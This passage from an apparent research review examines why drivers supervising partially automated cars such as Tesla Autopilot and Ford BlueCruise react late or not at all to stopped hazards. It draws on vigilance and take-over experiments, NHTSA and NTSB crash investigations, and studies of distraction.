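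Fading attention counts against partial automation only if it fades more than in manual driving. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2024), in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, compared the two over 40 minutes. According to Scanlon and colleagues' summary, people detected fewer hazards over time in both conditions, but only those supervising the automation became worse at telling hazards from harmless cars.

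### Tests on real roads

Only two of the 20 studies in McWilliams and Ward's table took place on real roads. To isolate the effect of monitoring, McWilliams and Ward left out studies in which people did other things while the car drove.

*Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems* (Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, 2023) later tested whether attention fades when people drive production cars on the road. It used four: a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue. People drove with and without the automation while responding to a detection task, and the researchers compared the drivers' response times over eight consecutive periods. Performance declined over time, and the decline was worse when the automation was on. This is the best evidence that the effect exists outside the simulator.

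Detection tasks still give only indirect evidence about attention. In a typical task, a small light or a vibration goes off every few seconds and the driver presses a button strapped to her finger. Researchers use this method partly because they cannot safely put a stopped car in her path. But a slow response may mean either that her attention has drifted or that she is concentrating so hard on the road that she has little attention left for the signal.

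The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research organisation, chose the second interpretation. Its study *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* suggests, based on results from a similar task, that drivers may at first pay more attention to the road with Level 2 automation than without it. After about six weeks' practice, attention to driving had fallen on easy roads, but a change over weeks is different from attention fading during a single drive.

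Observations of ordinary commuting are less worrying. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, filmed people driving to work for six to eight weeks in cars with Level 2 systems. The drivers had to leave the automation off one day a week so that the researchers could compare driving with and without it on the same roads. The researchers found no significant rise in visible fatigue when the automation was on. Drivers tended to switch it on when the driving was easy, which was when they were already at risk of getting tired.

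Camera footage cannot show whether a driver's mind is wandering, however, and a commute may be too short or too varied for attention to fade. The results were worse on a longer motorway trip. *Drivers tune out in semi-autonomous vehicles*, from the University of Windsor, describes a study in which 30 volunteers drove a Tesla on Ontario's Highway 401. Some began to doze off while the car was steering.

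### Time on task in crash records

If attention fades during a drive, crashes should become more likely as the minutes pass. Investigators have published how long Autopilot had been in use before a few of the Tesla crashes. At Williston, it had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. According to the NTSB, it had been on continuously for almost 19 minutes at Mountain View and almost 14 minutes at Culver City. At Delray Beach, the driver had switched it on about ten seconds before the impact.

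Three of these four crashes happened after at least ten minutes with Autopilot, by which time the performance of Greenlee's volunteers was already declining. Without the lengths of the trips that ended safely, this timing does little to support the laboratory result, because crashes can cluster at whatever point in a drive most driving happens.

In a hypothetical fleet, drivers make a million trips with the automation on. Half the trips last 10 minutes, a quarter last 20 and a quarter last 40. A fully attentive driver would have one crash in every million minutes.

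| Invented figures | First 10 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes | 20 to 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips still under way at the start | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| Total minutes driven | 10 million | 5 million | 5 million |
| Crashes if attention stays constant | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Crashes if risk doubles after 10 minutes | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If attention stays constant, half of the crashes happen in the first ten minutes, and someone who had only the crash files might think that drivers become safer as they go along. If the risk doubles, a third of the crashes fall in each period, and the same person might think that time made no difference.

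Four crashes are also too few to test the prediction. In this fleet, the chance that exactly three of four would happen after the first ten minutes is 25% if attention stays constant and about 40% if the risk doubles after that point. The real pattern would therefore be only 1.6 times as likely under the laboratory's prediction as under constant attention, which is very weak evidence. The Delray Beach crash can't refute the prediction either, since nobody claims that fading attention causes every crash.

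A proper test of whether attention fades during a drive would need carmakers' logs of uneventful trips as well as data on more crashes. Researchers could then compare the crash rate in the fifth minute with the rate in the fiftieth on the same kind of road. The kind of road matters because people use automation mostly on easy roads, as Cooper and colleagues found, and long trips include more of these roads. The time since a driver switched on the automation is also different from the time she has been driving, and she may have been tired when she switched it on.

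### Fading attention and choosing to look away

Even with those logs, a rising crash rate could mean either that drivers' attention fades while they are still trying to watch the road, or that they get bored and decide to do something else. The vigilance experiments mainly test the first explanation. Greenlee and his colleagues removed the phones that bored participants could have turned to.

Several of the crash files point to distraction rather than fading attention. The Mountain View driver was distracted by a phone game, and the San Antonio driver was probably looking at the navigation display. Distraction alone could explain why each missed what was ahead. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. They found that mental workload did not differ significantly between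 manual and partly automated driving, but people were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when the automation was on.

A lapse of attention is not always easy to distinguish from a decision to stop monitoring. Mishler and Chen suggest that when monitoring becomes too dull or tiring, people shift their attention to something more interesting, often their own thoughts. The same boredom may lead one driver to start daydreaming after 20 minutes, perhaps without deciding to, and another to pick up a phone deliberately.

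A camera can help prevent crashes by detecting a driver looking at a phone, but it may miss a driver whose attention has faded, because she may still be facing the road. Gaze records can also help investigators distinguish distraction from fading attention. If a driver's eyes were on a stopped car for several seconds and she never braked, fading attention is a plausible explanation, along with sleepiness, alcohol or a belief that the car would stop. If she was looking at a screen, the vigilance experiments explain much less.

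## Late or absent reactions to hazards in plain view

A driver who faces a stopped car for several seconds and never brakes may be slow to react, or she may see the car without realising that she has to do anything. Research on how people take back control from automation mostly measures how quickly they react. In the usual experiment, the automation reaches a limit, the car issues a take-over request, and the experimenters measure the driver's reaction time, called the take-over time.

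### Taking over from a simulated car

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, ran an experiment in a BMW simulator three years before the Williston crash. Thirty-two BMW employees rode along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h (75 mph) behind another vehicle. Periodically, they spent 30 seconds on a visual task, either on a handheld tablet or on a screen in the centre console. After about 14 minutes, while they were doing the task, the vehicle ahead swerved into the middle lane and revealed an accident in their own lane. At that moment their car sounded a tone and showed an icon. Half of the drivers had five seconds before they would hit the wreck, and the other half had seven.

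The researchers excluded four people because the accident had drawn their attention and changed how they reacted. Of the remaining 28, those with five seconds began to brake after an average of 2.06 seconds, and those with seven began after an average of 3.10 seconds. The second group therefore used about half of its two extra seconds before braking. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The others could have hit a car in their blind spot if there had been one.

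A small comparison group drove by hand and reacted sooner, even though they got no warning. Those with five seconds began to brake or steer after 1.23 seconds on average, a figure based on only four people because it excludes one who acted before the wreck came into view. They also drove more smoothly, with peak forces in their manoeuvres averaging 0.29 g, against 0.69 g for the people coming out of automation. Gold and his colleagues concluded that people with less warning react faster but worse, and that even seven seconds did not fully make up for having been disengaged from driving.

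The simulated car was more automated than a Tesla or a Ford with BlueCruise. The researchers told drivers that the system was flawless and that they did not have to monitor it unless it asked them to take over. They also programmed it to detect its limits reliably. This corresponds to Level 3 on the SAE scale, where the driver may do other things until the car prompts her to take over. A Level 2 driver is instructed to monitor the system constantly, and her car may reach a limit without detecting it.

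### The average take-over time

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments involving a total of 4,556 participants. Many of the experiments tested several conditions, so they yielded 520 average take-over times. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

The longest take-over time came from an experiment in which the car started a 60-second countdown, so the drivers had no reason to hurry. The mean was 2.25 seconds when a collision was less than about eight seconds away or the experimenters had told people to react as fast as they could, and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent situations. Take-over time therefore partly measures how long people think they can wait, and Zhang and his colleagues called for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation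 to do so.

In experiments that compared two conditions directly, people holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over than people who were not. People who had already been through one take-over were a second faster the second time. People responded 1.41 seconds faster to an audible or vibrating request than to a purely visual one, although few experiments tested this. The effect of practice matters for real crashes because an owner who meets her first dangerous failure after a year of driving has had no practice responding to one.

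Only 62 of the 520 averages came from Level 2 automation. Their mean was 2.14 seconds, compared with 2.80 for higher levels, as one would expect if Level 2 volunteers were watching the road as instructed. The analysis excluded experiments in which people had to keep a hand on the wheel, as Tesla requires of Autopilot drivers. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car.

An average also hides the slowest people, who are most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warned that some individuals could have taken much longer than the means suggest, and described collisions as outliers in the distribution. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, cite an earlier review's similar point that designing for the average driver leaves out much of the driving population. In Gold's seven-second group, the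 first deliberate steering input came after 3.65 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.33. A driver two standard deviations slower would have started to steer with about 0.7 seconds left. A driver who never acts has no take-over time, so the mean cannot show how many such drivers there were.

### Five seconds at 70 mph

At 70 mph a car covers about 31.3 metres a second, so a stopped car that comes into view five seconds ahead is about 156 metres (513 feet) away. If the driver brakes hard, at the 0.7 g used in the Williston calculation, she needs about 71 metres to stop, plus the distance the car covers before she reacts.

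| Reaction time | Where the figure comes from | Distance before braking | Total to stop | Result with 156 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | Assumption used for Williston | 47 m | 118 m | Stops 38 m short |
| 2.14 s | Mean for Level 2 experiments | 67 m | 138 m | Stops 18 m short |
| 2.72 s | Mean for all experiments | 85 m | 156 m | Stops almost touching |
| 3.61 s | Mean for people holding a device | 113 m | 184 m | Hits it at about 44 mph |

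A driver who reacts in the overall mean time can only just stop for a hazard five seconds away. That may be a little pessimistic, since a hazard that close counts as urgent, and a driver who reacts in the mean time for urgent situations would stop with about 15 metres to spare. Drivers can also often steer around an obstacle in less distance than they need to stop. If the stopped car comes into view eight seconds ahead, the driver has 250 metres and can react quite slowly and still avoid it.

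One second of hard braking slows a car by about 15 mph, so a driver travelling at about 70 mph who starts braking only one second before impact still hits the obstacle at about 55 mph.

### Seeing the hazard and waiting

All of this assumes the driver knows she has to act. A take-over request alerts her to this, but in a silent failure she has to work it out herself.

When researchers compared conditions with and without a request within a single experiment, the request made people 0.58 seconds faster. Across Zhang's 520 averages, however, the mean was 2.40 seconds without a request and 2.75 seconds when the car issued one. Only 34 of those averages came from conditions without a request. Experiments at Level 3 and above were much more likely to include one, and they also tended to give people something else to do.

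*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a recent simulator study, measured both when drivers first looked at a hazard and when they responded. It used three hazards that developed into conflicts, including a pedestrian who came from the left. Drivers began to respond significantly later with the automation on than when driving by hand, and were closer to a collision when they did. The automation had no clear effect on when they first looked at the pedestrian, so the delay in that case apparently came between seeing him and responding.

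In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) found the most extreme form of the same gap. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised a car with highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead pulled out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. The situation was nearly the same as in Gold's simulator, except that Victor's drivers had to supervise throughout.

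The researchers tried to keep drivers involved by giving them explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, and by reminding them to supervise. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road ahead and their hands on the wheel. But even with these measures, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. With a sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%.

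Victor and his colleagues attributed the late or absent reactions to a mistaken expectation. The drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it, and by the time it was clear that the car would not, it was too late. On this view, an engaged driver understands that she has to act, and watching the road and holding the wheel don't guarantee that understanding. The researchers recommended that designers either build automation that does not rely on the driver at all or make the driver's role impossible to misunderstand.

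Fading attention probably cannot explain a crash rate of 28%, although half an hour is long enough for a vigilance decrement. Scanlon's volunteers hardly ever missed a badly parked car during an hour of supervision. However, they knew they had to respond to every one, while Victor's drivers had to decide whether they or the car should deal with the object.

The test track may have made waiting seem safer than it would on a motorway, because participants could reasonably assume that nobody would let them come to harm. Some may also have thought a garbage bag was not worth swerving for, which makes the stationary car the more convincing test. On the other hand, participants had only half an hour to learn to trust the automation, whereas an owner may have had a year.

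Nilsson had already suggested in 1995 that drivers expected too much of their cruise control. In 2018, Victor's team added evidence about where drivers were looking, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that they had not seen the object.

### Emergency vehicles on the motorway

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles at the scene of earlier accidents. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes 16 such crashes, a few of them with road-maintenance trucks. All 16 happened on motorway-type roads, where Tesla intended Autopilot to be used, unlike the road in the Williston crash.

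In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In most of the crashes, the forward collision warning came on immediately before impact, and automatic emergency braking then intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. Even the fastest group in Zhang's analysis needed 0.69 seconds to begin responding, so a handover that late left drivers almost no time to act.

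In the 11 crashes for which investigators had detailed data on the driver's actions, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. All 11 had their hands on the wheel, according to the cars' records. Nine of the 11 cars had shown no attention alert until the last minute before the crash, and four of those had shown none at all since the driver last switched Autopilot on. Elsewhere in the same document, NHTSA counts only two drivers who received an alert in the last five minutes. The two counts are hard to reconcile, but on either one, many drivers crashed despite having satisfied the car's test of attention.

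The drivers in the emergency-vehicle crashes were apparently holding the wheel, and it did not help them. At Williston, the car detected the driver's hands for about 1% of the time on Autopilot, so stricter demands to hold the wheel might arguably have kept the driver watching. NHTSA found the same pattern as in the emergency-vehicle crashes when it looked closely at 191 crashes of various kinds. It set aside 85 because of external factors, such as other vehicles' actions, or because it lacked the information for a firm assessment. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor seemed to be that the driver did not respond enough. Detailed logs existed for 43 of the 106, and in 37 of these the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second.

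These crashes closely resemble those on Victor's test track, where drivers with their hands on the wheel did not react to a stationary obstacle. But NHTSA did not report where the 11 drivers were looking. A driver with her hands on the wheel may have been watching the fire engine and expecting the car to slow down. She may equally have been looking at the centre screen, or at a phone held up in her line of sight. Victor's experiment shows that the first explanation is possible, but the crash data cannot show how often it is correct.

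### Hazards visible for five seconds or more

By 2024 NHTSA had reviewed many more Tesla crashes, 956 in total. It set aside 489, for instance because another driver was at fault or there was too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467 (45%), the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. These crashes killed 14 people. In most of the others, the car slid off a slippery road or left its lane after the driver had accidentally switched off the automated steering.

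For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least ten seconds in 19 of them and for five to ten seconds in another 40. In those 59 crashes (54%), a driver reacting in the average simulator time could have stopped from 70 mph, or nearly stopped. The hazard would have been visible for two to five seconds in 42 crashes and for less than two seconds in the other eight. Slow reactions could explain many of these 50 crashes. At 70 mph, a driver with three seconds has 94 metres and would not stop in time even after reacting in a second and a half.

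Investigators also checked the cars' logs to see how drivers responded in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver did not brake or braked less than one second before impact. In 78%, the driver did not steer or steered equally late. A driver with the average take-over time who first saw the hazard five seconds before reaching it would have braked for more than two of those seconds.

One of the fatal crashes closely resembled the first such crash, at Williston seven years earlier. In July 2023, near Warrenton, Virginia, a Tesla Model Y traveling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path on a rural road with cross traffic. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

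The visibility figures need careful reading because a hazard can be visible before anyone could recognise it as one. A car stopped 300 metres ahead looks much like a moving car until the gap starts to close. The files also leave out most drivers who reacted in time, which makes late reactions look more common than they are. But this selection cannot explain why a driver with a hazard in view for ten seconds did nothing. She did not respond to it at all, or not until it was almost upon her, which is different from a slow reaction by the standards of any take-over experiment.

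### What the reaction times foresaw

The crashes bear out one prediction from reaction-time research. By 2013, Gold and his colleagues had shown that drivers taking over from automation need a few seconds to act, even with a clear warning, and longer to act well. A car that gives up control less than a second before an impact therefore leaves the driver no real chance to respond. Anyone designing Autopilot's warnings could have learned this from the literature, although most of it came slightly later. Of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected, 116 date from 2015 or later.

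The same research did not predict that drivers would fail to respond in time to hazards that were visible for longer. A designer who knew only that the average take-over time was between two and three seconds would have expected most drivers to avoid a fire engine that was visible for eight. The experiments gave no reason to think otherwise, because they measured how quickly people can respond once a request or an obvious emergency has made it clear that they have to. The drivers in NHTSA's longer cases had time to respond, but evidently either did not see the hazard or did not think they had to deal with it.

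The older work on complacency came closer to the behaviour on the road, since Parasuraman's volunteers also failed to act on faults that the automation did not flag. Victor's experiment came closest and suggests a specific cause, but it was published two years after the Williston crash. Neither shows how often that cause operates in traffic. The 28% on the test track cannot be compared with the 82% in NHTSA's files, because the first is a share of people who met a hazard and the second is a share of people who crashed.

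### The recall of December 2023

NHTSA reached a conclusion much like Victor's. According to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), Tesla had combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with automation that gave them great confidence. The result was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. NHTSA had also reviewed publications on partial automation, so its agreement with Victor is not fully independent evidence.

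On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covered 2,031,220 cars, every model it had produced with any version of Autopilot. Tesla accepted in the filing that the controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update. According to Tesla's description, which the news site Teslarati reproduced, the update includes further checks when the driver turns on automated steering, uses it away from motorway-type roads or approaches traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly fail to show that they are paying attention eventually lose the feature.

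NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024. It simultaneously opened a recall query to assess whether the remedy was adequate, because cars had crashed after receiving the update and its own preliminary tests of updated cars had raised concerns. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, by January 2026. That figure does not measure whether drivers now react in time.

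The test-track results give some reason to doubt that drivers who are watching the road will always react to a hazard in time. Victor's reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel but didn't prevent the crashes, and the update's more frequent attention checks are a stricter version of those reminders. The update could still prevent many collisions if most of the drivers in NHTSA's files were looking elsewhere. It should do less for those who were watching the hazard and waiting for the car to brake.

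### Warnings in fog and glare

NHTSA is now asking whether another Tesla system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can detect when it needs the driver. FSD is partial automation that works on city streets as well as motorways. It relies entirely on cameras, which sun glare, fog or dust can blind, so Tesla added software to detect when visibility is too poor for them and alert the driver. Gold's simulated car always detected its limits because the researchers had built it to, whereas FSD has to detect poor visibility using the same cameras that are impaired.

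NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four reported crashes and had identified nine, in which one person died, by the end of the preliminary stage. It upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates that the inquiry covers 3,203,754 cars and lists six more incidents that may be related. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not alert the driver until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

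Tesla began work on an improved version of the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the new version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. As of March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data had kept it from consistently identifying all the relevant crashes, so nine may be an undercount.

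In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, NHTSA said that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they had to step in. It asked Tesla whether a series of public statements overstated what FSD can do, including a post by the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Musk was replying to a claim that the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Owners who believe such statements have a reason to wait for the car to act, as the drivers in Victor's study did.

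In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the accompanying chime. In Zhang's comparison, drivers responded 1.41 seconds later to purely visual requests than to audible ones, and a car at 70 mph travels about 44 metres in that time. This is only a rough guide to the effect of removing the chime, because the comparison rests on a handful of experiments. The real effect could be smaller, since a message about poor camera vision is not an order to take over at once, or larger, since a driver who is looking away may miss a silent message altogether. Tesla may have made the change because chimes that sound too often annoy people and teach them to ignore later ones. NHTSA asked for the studies behind the decision.

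The agency also asked Tesla for any research it has on how fast drivers react when they have to intervene, and asked how the company recruited the people it tested. Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. The Associated Press noted in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) that the inquiry could end in a recall of all 3.2 million cars.

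## Looking away: other tasks and habits that grow with use

Some of the drivers who never braked may have been looking at something else. The vigilance experiments show little about how often that happens, because Greenlee and his colleagues took away participants' phones. Researchers at the University of Leeds instead put entertainment in a simulated car and let drivers decide whether to use it.

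### DVDs and snacks on a simulated motorway

Carsten, Lai and colleagues (2012), in *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving*, asked 49 high-mileage drivers to drive the same 55 miles of simulated motorway three times, taking about 45 minutes each time. On the first drive, they steered and controlled the speed themselves. On the second, the car controlled the speed for 25 of them and the steering for the other 24. On the third, it controlled both for everyone. Drivers could bring magazines, puzzles, snacks or make-up, and the car had a DVD screen. The researchers told them that the automation was 100% reliable, but that they should take as much care as on a real road.

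| Average share of the drive with a DVD running | Driving by hand | One function automated | Both automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed automated first (25 drivers) | 3.5% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Steering automated first (24 drivers) | 1.6% | 18.0% | 43.7% |

Automating the speed made almost no difference on its own, but automating the steering did. Carsten and colleagues attributed this to how much each task requires drivers to watch the road. Drivers who are steering have to follow the path of the road, and they know that a small error will soon take them out of the lane. To keep their distance on a quiet motorway, they only have to check now and then that nothing is close in front. Automated steering therefore removes their main reason to look up. Even among the 24 drivers who never switched on the DVD, the share of glances at the centre of the road fell as the car took over more of the driving.

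The direct comparison between the two groups was not statistically significant, so the special role of steering is plausible but not established. Everyone also drove by hand first and with full automation last, so people may have been more inclined to watch a film simply because they were on their third trip down the same road.

In *Behavioural changes in drivers experiencing highly-automated vehicle control in varying traffic conditions*, Jamson, Merat and colleagues (2013) dealt with the second problem by varying the order of the drives. They also tested 49 drivers in the Leeds simulator, once driving by hand and once with both functions automated, in light and heavy traffic. Drivers had a DVD running for 2.6% of the time when they drove by hand and 32.5% when the car drove. The share of their gaze on the centre of the road fell from 74.5% to 54.0%. With automation, drivers also spent much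 less time in the overtaking lane, apparently because they would rather stay behind slower traffic than take back control.

Drivers using the automation looked at the road more in heavy traffic than in light traffic, while drivers steering by hand looked at it equally in both. Jamson and colleagues called this promising because it suggests that people return their attention to the road when supervision becomes more demanding. But drivers using the automation watch least on a quiet road, where they also have the least reason to expect a stopped car.

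Both experiments probably made other tasks more tempting than they are in real traffic. The researchers supplied the entertainment and told people they could use it, and nothing dangerous happened on the road. Few people would start a film in their own car at 70 mph with police nearby. The figures probably measure what people will do when they feel safe and have permission.

Another experiment from the same laboratory suggests that the tasks cause much of the harm. In *Highly automated driving, secondary task performance and driver state*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2012) found that people supervising the automation responded well to incidents unless a second task drew their attention away. Parasuraman's volunteers had also monitored their gauges well unless they had other tasks to do. But drivers of highly automated cars who have no second task are more prone to fatigue than people driving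 by hand without one (He and Donmez, 2019).

### The General Motors experiments

General Motors and the US Federal Highway Administration sponsored a project on systems much closer to those in the crash files. Dingus, the director of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, classifies these systems as Level 2 in slides. The researchers wanted to know how willing drivers were to do other tasks and where they looked.

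A project led by Eddy Llaneras used a simulator in Indianapolis and a GM test track in Michigan. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet (June 2012) reported that people doing other things tended to look away from the road "frequently, but briefly". The following year, Llaneras and his colleagues reported that drivers paid less attention to the road with several automated functions than with simpler assistance. This matches the pattern in the Leeds experiments, but with drivers in a real car on a track.

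GM also reported that features such as a forward collision alert increased drivers' focus on the road by 126% when the steering was automated. The magazine did not define "focus", but if it means the share of time spent looking ahead, drivers without those features must have looked at the road at most about 44% of the time, because a 126% increase from a larger share would exceed 100%. Llaneras told Work Truck, another trade magazine, that drivers were already taking risks with their phones and would probably continue, so engineers might as well make it safer.

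### What a longer glance costs

Drivers who look away from the road for the same total time can face very different risks. Suppose two drivers each spend 24 seconds of a minute looking at a screen, one in 24 one-second glances and the other in four six-second glances. At 70 mph, the second driver travels more than 600 feet during each glance.

Horrey and Wickens studied how longer glances inside the car affected manual drivers' responses to hazards that began about 2.5 seconds from collision. According to the NTSB, drivers who had glanced inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds on average to respond, and none of them crashed. Those who had glanced for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds and crashed more often. The longer glances therefore cut the time left to avoid the hazard from about a second to half a second.

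One likely reason is that a driver's picture of the traffic goes out of date while she looks away, and she needs time to rebuild it. If so, the length of each look back at the road matters as well as the length of each glance away. A driver who looks up for a fraction of a second may see the car ahead without realizing that it has stopped.

### The San Antonio crash

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home from San Antonio to Houston, following navigation directions to a charging station. He had bought his Ford Mustang Mach-E new, and it had covered about 12,000 miles. The car was in the centre lane of Interstate 10 at almost 75 mph, in a 70 mph zone, with BlueCruise in its hands-free mode.

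A 1999 Honda CR-V had stopped in the same lane. Investigators could not establish why, but its driver's blood alcohol was roughly four times the Texas legal limit, which may have contributed. The Ford hit the Honda from behind and overturned it. The Honda's driver died, and the Ford's driver had minor injuries. The recorders showed no braking or evasive steering by the Ford or its driver.

The conditions were good for seeing the Honda. The road was straight, dry and lit, and nothing blocked the view for the last 1,300 feet, which the Ford covered in about 12 seconds. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. Traffic was sparse. A woman ahead of the Ford had seen the Honda in time to change lanes, which she did a little faster than usual but without jerking the wheel. She saw the collision in her mirror 5 to 15 seconds later, by her varying estimates. The NTSB concluded from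 this and other evidence that she had not been directly in front of the Ford, so her car did not hide the Honda.

BlueCruise had warned the Ford's driver twice about looking away, with a chime and a message, 29 and 8 seconds before the impact. Each warning meant that he had been looking away continuously for at least five seconds and possibly eight. To trigger the second warning, he must have looked away at least 13 seconds before the crash, so he was already looking elsewhere when the Honda came into view. The Honda was about 880 feet away by the time of that warning. If the woman changed lanes between the Honda's appearance and the warning, he would have missed that clue as well.

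He must have looked up soon afterwards, because the warnings did not escalate. Nobody knows how long he kept looking up, because the detailed gaze record covers only the final five seconds. During those seconds he looked back and forth between the road and the console screen, where the navigation directions would have been. The distances below are calculated from his speed.

| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Length of glance | Distance to the Honda when the glance began |
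|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Console | 1.4 s | 550 ft |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 390 ft |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Console | 1.6 s | 350 ft |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 175 ft |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Console | 1.0 s | 130 ft |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 20 ft |

He looked at the road for one second out of five. (Elsewhere in its report the NTSB gives a total of 0.4 seconds, which seems to be the length of the longest single glance.) If he had recognised the Honda on the glance that began 3.6 seconds before the collision, and begun braking two seconds later, he would have had another 1.6 seconds of braking. That would have cut his speed by about 25 mph, and he might have avoided the collision by steering.

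A driver judges that a car ahead has stopped mainly by how fast it grows in her field of view, and a 0.4-second glance leaves little time to see it grow. At 390 feet, a car about six feet wide spans 0.9 degrees. By the end of that first glance, the Honda's apparent width had grown by about a tenth of a degree.

The man told the police that he had seen "a black thing, and that's about all". He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, though he might have glanced at the screen. He may well have believed he was paying attention, since he had looked up every second or two.

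He might instead have been sleepy. In the camera's one photograph, taken two seconds before the impact, his left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open, and his head is at or near the headrest. The Ford's camera is not designed to detect drowsiness. But according to the gaze record, he was looking at the console at that moment, and people's eyelids drop when they look down. A man falling asleep would also be unlikely to switch his gaze so regularly between two places. A police officer found no signs of intoxication. The driver had made no calls and sent no texts on one phone in the previous three hours, but the NTSB could not obtain the records for a second phone.

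### How short glances reset the timer

BlueCruise gave no warning in the last five seconds, and its attention monitor classified the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. This happened because of how the timer works.

The timer starts when the driver's eyes leave the windscreen and triggers the first alert at five seconds. If the camera detects a forward gaze before then, even for 0.2 seconds, the timer returns to zero. In San Antonio, it had run for at least 1.4 seconds when the driver looked up for 0.4 seconds and reset it. His last two looks ahead reset it after 1.6 seconds and then one second, so it never came close to the five seconds needed for an alert.

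In principle, a driver could repeatedly look at a screen for 4.8 seconds and at the road for 0.2 without ever receiving an alert. He would be looking away 96% of the time and, at the Ford's speed, would travel more than 500 feet between looks at the road.

In his last glances, the driver looked up far more often than he needed to, so they do not suggest that he had learned to beat the timer. They lasted 1.0 to 1.6 seconds, about what one would expect from someone reading a map a little at a time, and all were within the two-second limit that NHTSA recommends for in-car devices. Horrey and Wickens found the slower responses with glances longer than 1.6 seconds, so their result applies better to the earlier glances of five seconds or more. The final glances were dangerous because they came in quick succession, with too little time looking at the road in between.

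The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates car safety, sets stricter conditions for its top ratings. A car must warn a driver who looks away for three seconds. It must also detect repeated short glances that add up to ten seconds within a 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets that count.

A monitor using the three-second rule would have warned the San Antonio driver at least ten seconds before the impact, two seconds or more before the Ford's last warning. The rule on repeated glances might not have triggered a warning before the crash, even though the NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over the limit. If he had looked ahead for two seconds between the two warnings, the count would have started again and might not have reached ten. The NTSB asked Ford to make the monitors in its new vehicles warn about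 accumulated short glances, and asked NHTSA to require this of every new car with partial automation.

The NTSB attributed the driver's distraction to over-reliance and noted that he seemed to understand the system. Earlier in the trip, BlueCruise had twice told him to put his hands on the wheel, and he had done so within two seconds each time. A driver looking for a charging station in an ordinary car might also glance repeatedly at a map, but she could hardly look away for five seconds twice in half a minute at 75 mph without drifting out of her lane. BlueCruise made the long glances possible, which fits Carsten's explanation of why automated steering lets drivers look away. The glances don't show that he trusted the car to stop for a Honda, since he may not have thought about stopped cars at all.

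### A month with the automation

Nobody in the Leeds experiments used the automation for more than about an hour and a half, but owners use it for years and may develop habits. Researchers have tested whether this happens by lending people cars fitted with cameras.

*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), summarises two such studies by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, led by IIHS scientist Ian Reagan, 29 volunteers each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with partial automation on than with it off.

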